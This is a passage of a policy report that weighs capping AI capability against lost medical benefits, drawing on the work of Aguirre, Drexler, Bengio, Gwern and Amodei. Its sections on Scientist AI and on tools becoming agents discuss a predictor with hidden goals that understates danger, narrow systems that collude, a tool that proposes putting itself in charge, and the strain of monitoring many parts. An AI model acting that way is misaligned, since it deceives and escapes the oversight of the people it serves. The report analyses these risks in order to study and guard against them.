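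Aguirre would enforce the line partly through liability. Developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless, while those who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face the ordinary rules. He also proposes a limit of 10^27 computing operations per model, more than any developer had used when he wrote. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, needed about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, so the limit would allow a tool that used five million times as much as AlphaFold (own arithmetic). But the limit would apply equally to general and narrow models, and Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may force regulators to lower it.

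Aguirre thinks that people "may lose surprisingly little" if AI capability is capped. The world already has biologists and nuclear physicists, and he would rather give them powerful instruments than replace them. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who guesses that models no bigger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but says that if humanity waits, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is too generous, because it leaves out the people who will die during the wait because narrow tools fail to save them.

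### Two ways to look for a drug

K. Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed a way to build very capable AI without a single system that pursues its own goals. A search for a Parkinson's drug, an example neither of them uses, shows how the two designs differ.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. The LessWrong entry *AI Services (CAIS)* explains that a service does one task with limited resources in a limited time. The leader of the Parkinson's project might start with a service that reads the literature and returns 20 proteins that could drive the disease. After she picks one, a second service predicts the protein's shape, a third proposes 10,000 molecules that might bind to it, a fourth discards those likely to damage the liver, and a fifth works out how to make the best 50. Each service stops when it has delivered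 its result. Only the project leader has the goal of curing Parkinson's, so no service has a reason to resist if she gives up.

Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. He told TIME, in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that people don't need AI agents to enjoy AI's rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible but no goals, and it could act only by stating probabilities. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to answer questions.

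Given the research on Parkinson's, a Scientist AI would record that certain authors claim a protein kills nerve cells, and treat whether it does as an open question. It would then assign probabilities to rival theories of the cause, for example 50 percent to a misfolded protein, 30 percent to failing mitochondria and 20 percent to inflammation. Simpler theories start with a higher probability, since each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its initial probability.

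The system would next suggest the experiment that should reduce its uncertainty the most. An experiment that settles whether a theory with probability p is true yields, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit for the first theory, 0.88 for the second and 0.72 for the third, so the first is the best one to test if the experiments cost the same (own arithmetic). People run the experiment, add the result to the data and ask again. Eventually they ask how likely a particular molecule is to slow the disease. A second copy of the system acts as a guardrail, blocking any answer or experiment that seems too likely to cause harm.

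In Drexler's design the project leader connects the pieces, whereas a Scientist AI would hold all the knowledge itself. A superhuman Scientist AI might outperform people at nearly all intellectual work and so fall under the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition, even if it never acted. Aguirre's rules could allow it as a passive system. So anyone drafting a cap that keeps narrow tools legal has to specify whether "narrow" refers to a system's knowledge or its actions.

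### A safety proof with two unknown numbers

The main later result on Scientist AI concerns its safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. Their method never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. To bring about a serious harm, the predictor would have to understate the danger consistently across many answers, and they expect very few predictors to do so by accident. Their theorem is

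chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in a million (own arithmetic).

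Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours harm. The argument for C is weaker, because training can produce a trait as a side effect of something it rewards. They acknowledge this but assume the effect is limited.

The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. None of this shows how good a Scientist AI would be at science. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on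 short theories in particular fields.

### Whether an agent would do the work better

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that designs like these give up too much, because AIs limited to computation will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act for themselves. An agent can choose its own experiments, decide which calculations are worth doing, and learn from the results.

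Choosing experiments well is valuable. Suppose one of 1,024 genes causes a disease, and a single test can show whether any chosen group of genes includes it. Testing one gene at a time takes about 512 tests on average, while splitting the remaining genes in half each time takes ten. The halving rule is just the information formula above with p set to one half, so a Scientist AI could recommend the same ten tests without having any goals. The main disadvantage is having to wait for people to run them.

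That wait matters much more in some fields than in others. If a person needs an hour to approve and start each test, a round of testing takes 61 times as long when the test is a one-minute computer run, but only 0.3 percent longer when it is a two-week cell culture (own arithmetic). So Gwern's argument is strong for mathematics and software but much weaker for medicine, where clinical trials take years. It could become stronger in the laboratory sciences as robots take over the bench work. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British funding agency ARIA, describes systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and start again, though the agency says it is seeing only the "early shoots".

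His point about choosing calculations is harder to answer. Anyone working on a difficult problem has to decide which ideas to pursue and when to drop them. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put whatever agency this requires into separate code that people can inspect, and they use the predictor to check the output. They thereby accept that some agency is useful, and they move the danger into a part of the system that their theorem doesn't cover. Bengio has since told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the same honest predictor could even drive a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics mentioned in that interview worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, but a cap that stopped the race would allow more time to develop it.

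Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies build agents because customers want them, which is a reason for a law as well as a safer design. They also say that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. If so, regulators who allowed very capable tools might get agents anyway. Aguirre partly agrees, warning that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others.

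People could also turn a tool into an agent on purpose. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do next and carry out the answers. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool might itself suggest becoming an agent. Asked for the best plan to cure Parkinson's, it could correctly answer that the laboratory should put the AI in charge, because the AI is its most capable resource.

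### Problems that cross fields

Developing a drug for Parkinson's may require knowledge of genetics, chemistry, brain imaging and a statistical flaw in an unrelated trial. A tool trained only on protein shapes will miss most of this. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars, which need broad knowledge of the world to drive safely, even though driving looks like a narrow task.

By a rough estimate, narrow tools could save most of the time that a general AI would save in developing a drug. Suppose they make 70 percent of the research ten times faster, while the other 30 percent, such as choosing what to study and connecting distant findings, stays at human speed. The research as a whole would then go 2.7 times faster, compared with ten times faster with a general AI that speeds up all of it. But if the project consists of six years of research and six years of trials that neither kind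 of AI can shorten, narrow tools would cut the total from 12 years to 8.2, and the general AI would cut it to 6.6. The narrow tools would therefore save 70 percent as much time as the general AI (own arithmetic).

A cap would also allow roughly human-level AI, which could take over some of the remaining work. Aguirre suggests using half of a model's computing budget for general training and half for a specialty. He expects the resulting model to have superhuman skill in one area and near-human general ability to support it. Bengio and colleagues propose training narrow systems to inherit abilities from a more powerful general one, but a cap that forbade the general system would rule this out.

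The estimate leaves out discoveries that narrow tools and human scientists would never make, and nobody knows how many of those there are. If ageing has dozens of interacting causes that no human mind can keep track of, a general superhuman scientist might be the only one able to treat it. Bostrom's case for haste relies heavily on a cure for ageing.

### Many tools as one system

Drexler's report, subtitled *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, argues that a comprehensive set of AI services would itself be general intelligence. These services can include AI research. Shah (2019), in a summary of the report, describes how this could automate AI development and lead to an intelligence explosion without any single dominant agent. Drexler's model therefore describes how superhuman ability could arrive, and is a poor guide to limiting it. A cap applied only to individual programs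 would fail to catch that ability, while one applied to the whole collection might forbid it.

Aguirre would allow such combinations as long as people could monitor and understand how the parts work together. Monitoring becomes expensive as the number of parts grows. If a drug company's services passed results to one another 10,000 times a day and a person spent five minutes checking each one, the company would need about 100 full-time reviewers (own arithmetic) and would be tempted to let another program do the checking.

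Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems might also collude, and their later theorem applies only to a single predictor. Aguirre wants developers to state the probability that a system will exceed its limits and to justify that figure. He says they can currently prove such properties only for short programs and simple rules. His answer to whether people can manage powerful tools at all is "a clear...maybe".

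### Narrow tools that are dangerous themselves

The service that discards poisonous molecules could also list the most poisonous ones for someone who wanted a weapon, and it would need neither autonomy nor generality to do so. Aguirre accepts that his three properties miss this danger, and says that an expert virology system should face stricter licensing even if it is narrow and passive. He also wants strong limits on which models developers may release for anyone to modify, because users can often remove the safety measures from such models.

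These limits would reduce the benefits of narrow tools, since fewer laboratories would have access to some of the models most useful for making vaccines. But they are not a reason to prefer superhuman general AI, which could help the same people make the same weapons.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could test the main claim by taking the most valuable scientific results of a given year and asking what kind of AI each one needed. AlphaFold's predictions support the claim. A theorem proved by a general model counts against it only if the model was stronger than a cap would allow. A theorem proved by a model below the cap shows that general reasoning is useful, but the cap would not have prevented it. Aguirre's case would be strong if specialised tools, human-level AI and human scientists could together have produced most of the results. It would largely fail if the best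 treatments came from general systems above the cap and specialised tools had failed on the same problems.

Two teams could test Gwern's argument by looking for drugs with the same budget and equipment, one using an agent that runs its own experiments and the other using a system that only gives advice. If the agent found much better drugs, and not just the same ones slightly sooner, that would be good evidence for his view. If the advised team kept up in work where each experiment takes weeks, tools would be enough for much of medicine.

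Researchers could test Scientist AI by training one with the same computing power as an ordinary model and comparing their accuracy on questions whose answers neither has seen. LawZero says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, so a clearly less accurate Scientist AI would count against that claim.

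## How much superhuman AI could cut deaths, and how soon

In Bostrom's models, death rates fall on the day a superhuman AI launches successfully. But people would first have to discover, test, make and deliver new treatments, and nobody knows whether any treatment can stop ageing. The delay and the uncertainty both reduce the expected benefit lost to a cap. Whether treatments can stop ageing matters far more than how soon they arrive, at least to someone who values distant years as much as near ones.

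### A century of biology in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. A cap at roughly human level would rule out the system he describes, which is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for weeks, directs laboratory robots, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

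Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with each part of a scientist's work. More intelligence would not make cells divide faster or supply data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but he thinks it will eventually find ways around many of them, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a test on cells.

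He is still optimistic because he thinks a handful of discoveries, roughly one a year, produce more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or cheap genome sequencing. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

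The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers only showed in 2007 that CRISPR is a bacterial immune system, so part of those 25 years went into laboratory work that a cleverer person would also have had to do.

Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, mainly because most do not depend on one another and many teams could work at once. But if each treatment still takes ten years to get from idea to patient, none of the extra ones will arrive before year ten. His forecast therefore also requires each project to become much shorter, because at today's pace one round of trial and error would take the whole decade. He assumes a few rounds, and about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well.

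From this he derives likely results that include the end of nearly all natural infectious disease, the prevention of Alzheimer's and a 95 percent fall in cancer. The cancer figure is higher than his reasoning supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. By this report's arithmetic, a century at that pace would cut the death rate by 87 percent, and a 95 percent cut would take about 148 years.

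Amodei has since repeated the forecast and given dates. At Davos in January 2025 he said that a doubling of the human lifespan was "not at all crazy" and could come as soon as 2030, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). In July 2026 he conceded to the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. That November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past*.

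Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also spoken of curing all diseases within about ten years. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such predictions "complete BS", according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years*.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A critic in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* saw no argument in the essay that AI would stop at the level of the best humans. Amodei does expect AI to keep improving, but he thinks each further gain in intelligence will help less once the speed of experiments and institutions limits progress. Whether he is right depends on how much of this delay is unavoidable.

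### Trials, approval and delivery

Developing a drug usually takes more than a decade and costs over $2 billion (Fortune, 2026). Clinical trials alone take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. The American trade group BIO, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, found that only 7.9 percent of drugs entering human trials won approval. Those that did took 10.5 years on average, including 1.3 years of regulatory review. The second of the three trial phases, which gives researchers their first good evidence of whether a drug works, had the lowest success rate, at 29 percent.

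An AI that understood disease better would choose better drugs to test. If 90 percent passed each of the last two phases of trials, the same number of candidates would yield almost five times as many approved drugs (own arithmetic), but each candidate would still have to go through the trials.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Suppose a disease kills 20 percent of patients within a year. To show reliably that a drug cuts this to 18 percent, researchers need about 12,000 patients. If the drug cuts it to 2 percent, they need only about 90 (own arithmetic, using the standard formula for comparing two groups). Finding 90 patients is quick, so a very good drug would save years of recruitment.

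Researchers would still have to wait a year to see who dies, and 90 patients would be too few to reveal rare harms. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

Amodei suggested in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this view flawed because the biggest barriers are rarely a lack of intelligence. One year is plausible for a drug that stops a quickly fatal disease, but much less so for one that prevents Alzheimer's, since healthy people would have to take it for years before anyone could tell whether fewer of them fell ill.

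The best precedent for speed is the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators cleared in about nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. But Covid was so common that large trials collected enough infections within months, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Delivery was slower, and a year after the first approvals, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

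Bostrom doubts that weaker AI would quickly lower death rates, but the hurdles he cites would also slow drugs developed by a superintelligence, unless it could predict their effects so well that regulators waived clinical trials.

### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Amodei's claim that medicines are generally put to use once developed is true of many drugs in rich countries, but not of several cheap treatments that could save the most lives. The World Health Organization estimates that tuberculosis killed about 1.2 million people in 2024, although a six-month course of inexpensive antibiotics cures most cases. Malaria, which is also cheap to prevent and treat, killed about 600,000. Together, the two diseases account for about 3 percent of the world's deaths.

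High blood pressure contributes to roughly 10 million deaths a year. Doctors have had effective pills for decades, and many now cost a few cents a day. Yet fewer than one in four people with the condition have it under control. Many don't know they have it. Others live far from a clinic or stop taking the pills because they feel well.

Better medicine could still help with some of this. An injection that lasted a year would be easier to stick to than a daily pill, and a good enough vaccine could make tuberculosis clinics unnecessary. Faster economic growth would also pay for more nurses. But a cap would still allow a phone app that reminds people to take their pills, because that doesn't need superhuman intelligence. These deaths can be attributed to the cap only if superhuman AI would have prevented them sooner than funding, political action and weaker AI will.

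Amodei recognizes part of the problem when he says that whether infectious disease disappears everywhere or only in some places depends on poverty and inequality. But his confidence is mainly about what AI could invent, and a forecast of falling death rates also requires confidence that those inventions will reach patients.

### Why the slowest tasks hold back the rest

The same problem appears in forecasts of economic growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. Total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

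Y = ( Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. When σ is below 1, even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the other tasks limit it.

The formula is easiest to follow when σ is one half, because it becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which is also how the times for the stages of a project add up. A laboratory that needs six years of research and six years of trials for each drug finishes one every 12 years. If AI made the research instant, it would finish one every six years, which only doubles its output. If σ were 0.3, the gain would be even smaller.

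If AI performed a set of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's costs, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so perfectly automating everything software now does would raise output by at most 2 percent if σ is one half or less. Jones and Tonetti put the share of work that people could do at a computer at one third. Infinite productivity in all of that work would raise output by about 18 percent. Even if AI did 95 percent of all tasks infinitely well, the economy would be about 3.6 times larger (own arithmetic), and it would then grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining 5 percent.

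The results are very sensitive to σ. At 0.75 instead of 0.3, automating the same third of the economy would more than triple output.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation also speeds up research, which produces better machines and so more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under steady growth. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this faster scenario, the model predicts infinite incomes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

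These dates are much less reliable than the basic logic. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines took over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. Both scenarios extend past trends, and neither includes the sudden arrival of a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

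One bottleneck in medicine is the time it takes to test drugs in people. Superhuman AI could do the chemists' work and robots the technicians', but finding out what a drug does to people over five years takes five years unless a simulation can replace the patients. Such a simulation would need detailed data on human bodies, much of which researchers have not yet collected.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits and make its dangers arrive sooner. AI has to fix nearly every link in the chain to produce growth, but someone who wants to do harm has to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system. Much of the danger could then come in the first years after a launch, before most of the benefit, which strengthens the case for using a delay to prepare.

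### Why curing diseases adds few years

People would not live for centuries even if every treatment on Amodei's list arrived tomorrow. From about age 30, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age, as cancer roughly does in some rich countries, would cut that risk by a quarter, to the level of someone 3.3 years younger. Life expectancy would therefore rise by only about three years (own arithmetic).

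The gain is small because a person who survives one disease of old age is still at risk from the others. A woman whose doctors cure her cancer at 78 still has an ageing heart and brain, and her risk of stroke or dementia keeps rising.

By the same calculation, longer extensions are much harder to achieve. Halving every risk of death would add about eight years, whereas in Jones's model of extinction risk it doubles life expectancy, because he assumes a risk of death that doesn't rise with age. OpenAI says that noncommunicable diseases, including cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes, cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide. Preventing that share of deaths at every age would add about 15 years. Adding 20 years would require preventing 82 percent, and doubling life expectancy from 75 to 150 would require cutting death rates more than 600-fold (own arithmetic).

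Amodei calls this doubling "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. But most of that increase came from saving children, who had their whole lives ahead of them. He acknowledges this and says the next doubling would require slowing ageing.

### Whether medicine can slow ageing

The main evidence against radical life extension comes from *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy rose by only about 6.5 years over that period, and the gains were slowing. The researchers concluded that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100.

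This is strong evidence about the medicine of those three decades, which mostly treated one disease at a time. We can infer little from it about drugs that slow ageing, because nobody in the data had taken one that was known to work. Olshansky and colleagues acknowledge this limit by qualifying their conclusion with "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed".

In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argues that the record age of about 122 reflects how doctors treat old people. He points out that the drug rapamycin, restricted diets and genetic changes lengthen animals' maximum lifespan and postpone many diseases of old age at once. The 2025 essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* adds that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms. Amodei cites turtles that live for 200 years and drugs that extend the maximum lifespan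 of rats by 25 to 50 percent.

The animal results show that the speed of ageing is not fixed, but it may still be hard to change in people. Worms live for only a few weeks, whereas humans already live far longer than most mammals of their size, so evolution may already have made the simplest improvements in us. The turtles show only that a body can last 200 years if it evolved to do so.

*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper co-written by the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks, doubts that cellular reprogramming (partly returning adult cells to a younger state) or any other leading proposal would let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body's parts depend on one another so closely that slowing ageing without serious side effects would be extremely hard. The review *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* reports an estimate, based on blood markers, that the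 body loses its ability to recover between the ages of 120 and 150. If so, Amodei's 150 would be near the upper limit, and living longer would require changing whatever sets that limit.

The most optimistic argument doesn't require a complete cure for ageing. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) takes up the idea that a modest first success often leads to much larger ones. People who gained 20 years from the first treatments might live to receive better ones. For this to continue indefinitely, medicine would have to reach "escape velocity", adding more than a year of remaining life every year. From 1990 to 2019, life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose by about 0.22 years each year (own arithmetic). Amodei considers escape velocity possible but says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

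### What a ten-year wait for treatments changes

The table shows the break-even risk, in percent, for a choice between launching superhuman AI now and never launching it. The figures were calculated for this report. They assume that after a safe launch, people would keep dying at today's rate for ten years while the AI develops and delivers treatments. They also use Bostrom's assumption that people would have 40 years left without AI.

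| Average remaining life once treatments arrive | Deaths fall at once | Deaths fall after ten years | At once, 3% discount rate | After ten years, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years (ageing stops) | 97.1 | 96.4 | 44 | 31 |
| 120 years (Amodei's lifespan of 150) | 66.7 | 60.9 | 30 | 20 |
| 60 years (ageing continues) | 33.3 | 28.0 | 15 | 9 |

For someone who does not discount future years of life, the ten-year wait barely matters if AI then stops ageing. About 22 percent of people would die during the wait at the model's death rate, but the rest would still live for many centuries. Whether AI stops ageing matters much more than the wait, as the last row shows.

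Discounting makes the wait matter more. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the acceptable risk falls from 44 to 31 percent even if ageing stops, because the very long life starts a decade later and so counts for less.

The wait for treatments also affects who loses from a cap. An 85-year-old in a rich country can expect to live about six more years, so most people that age would die before the treatments arrived even if the AI launched today. A one-year cap would delay the treatments by a year, and the lives lost would mainly be those of people who died during that year, many of whom are now in their sixties and seventies. The number of lives lost would be about the same as if the treatments arrived as soon as the AI launched.

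### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Drug trials could test the first half of Amodei's forecast within a few years. If AI helps researchers understand disease, far more than 29 percent of new drugs should pass the second phase. If he is also right about speed, the time from first human trial to approval should fall well below ten years for drugs with large effects. If the pass rate rose but the time did not fall, that would support Jones and Tonetti, because the next weak link would be limiting progress despite better knowledge.

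Drugs against ageing are harder to test because a trial that waits for people to die of old age takes decades. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological measure of ageing, one that stays accurate even when researchers design drugs to improve it. To validate it, researchers would have to show that people whose score improved on a drug later developed fewer diseases of several unrelated kinds. Such a result in 70-year-olds would be much better evidence that a drug slows human ageing than longer lifespans in worms.

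Researchers could eventually tell from death statistics whether medicine had cured individual diseases or slowed ageing. Cures for individual diseases lower the risk of dying at each age, but the risk still doubles about every eight years. Slower ageing would lengthen that doubling time. If the risk doubled every 16 years from the age of 30, an 80-year-old would face about the same risk as a 55-year-old today (own arithmetic).

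## What narrow and general AI have delivered so far

No AI has yet slowed ageing or visibly lowered a country's death rate, so estimates of the benefits lost to a cap have to rely on smaller results. Narrow tools have a longer record than general models, whose progress a cap would eventually stop. General models produced the most striking results of 2026, but scientists are still debating many of them.

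### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can do in the body. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. It compares the chain with related chains from other species to find positions that tend to change together, because two such positions probably touch once the protein has folded. It uses many such clues to predict the position of each atom, and gives each part of the prediction a confidence score.

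In 2022 DeepMind published AlphaFold's structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that biologists had catalogued. Laboratories had determined roughly 200,000 structures by experiment over the previous fifty years. DeepMind says that more than three million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

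AlphaFold has not replaced experiments, and it cannot show what a protein does or whether blocking it would help a patient. It usually predicts a single fixed structure, although proteins change shape as they work. When DeepMind first applied it to human proteins in 2021, its predictions were high-confidence for only 58 percent of the amino acids, partly because many stretches have no fixed shape. A 2024 version also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to possible drugs, but chemists still have to confirm the results. Six years after AlphaFold won an international prediction contest, no company appears to have gained approval for a medicine that started from one of its predictions.

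The program also depended on unusually good data. It learned from structures that experimenters had been adding to a public archive since 1971. Biologists have no archive of similar quality showing how whole cells or patients respond to drugs, so a narrow tool that predicts those responses may be much harder to build.

### A lung drug from specialised programs

Rentosertib is closer to reaching patients. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and kills about 40,000 Americans a year, according to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

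The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine reports in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) that it used one AI program to search for a protein that drives fibrosis and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The first program picked TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis before, according to the physician who leads the latest trial. Insilico needed only 78 molecules and 18 months for the early discovery work. DonanımHaber puts the usual time to reach human trials at four to five years.

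In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China received either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could blow out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres with the placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

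A gain in lung capacity is encouraging because the disease normally reduces it. But only 18 patients took the highest dose and 17 took the placebo. The trial's paper in *Nature Medicine* (2025) gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each group, and combining them gives a range of −11 to +248 millilitres for the difference between the groups (own arithmetic). That range includes zero, so chance could explain the result. Picking the best of three doses also makes a lucky result more likely.

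A larger, phase 3 trial should settle the question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken the drug. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, so patients could have the drug in late 2029 or 2030. AI may have saved a few years at the start of the process, but the trials take as long as usual.

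Even a complete cure for this disease would prevent only about 1.3 percent of American deaths and add about two months to life expectancy (our calculation, which assumes the disease causes the same share of deaths at every age). Insilico also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six ageing clocks, which estimate age from signs in the body. None of these clocks is yet the reliable measure of ageing that Amodei hopes for.

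### The crystals that GNoME predicted

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that another narrow tool, GNoME, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. DeepMind compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. A crystal counts as stable here if a calculation shows that it would not release energy by breaking down into other known materials. This does not mean that anyone has made the crystal or has a use for it.

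The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined DeepMind's list of predicted structures in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for ordinary use. DeepMind reported that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, but only about 0.2 percent of those it predicted to be stable (own arithmetic).

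A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, but the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reviewed the results and concluded that none was new. In the predicted structures, each kind of atom had its own fixed place, while in real crystals similar atoms often mix at random. Several of the "new" ordered compounds were probably known disordered ones.

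GNoME is still useful as a list of candidate materials, but people estimating the value of AI science should count materials that someone has made and found a use for. The same caution applies to general models, because they can now produce papers faster than experts can read them.

### An enzyme system with two discoverers

In February 2026 Anthropic still described its plans for science modestly. Jonah Cool, who works on its science partnerships, called AlphaFold "incredible" but told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was doing something different. He said its AI agents would take over slow analysis and coordination so that people could make the discoveries.

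By September Anthropic was crediting its model, Claude, with a discovery. Researchers asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent found short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, so it might lead to another gene-editing tool.

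Nobody yet knows what the system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN the results were "very interesting" but did not demonstrate gene editing. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and other scientists have yet to review the preprint.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had studied the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had shared some of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial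 intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). There is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work (NDTV, *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*).

The dispute affects who deserves credit more than it affects the value of the system. If Mestre's account is right, people found the system first, and it would soon have become known without Claude's search. Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. It is therefore fairer to compare Claude's 21 hours with a few months than with the Copenhagen group's four years, much of which presumably went into understanding the system, which Claude has not done.

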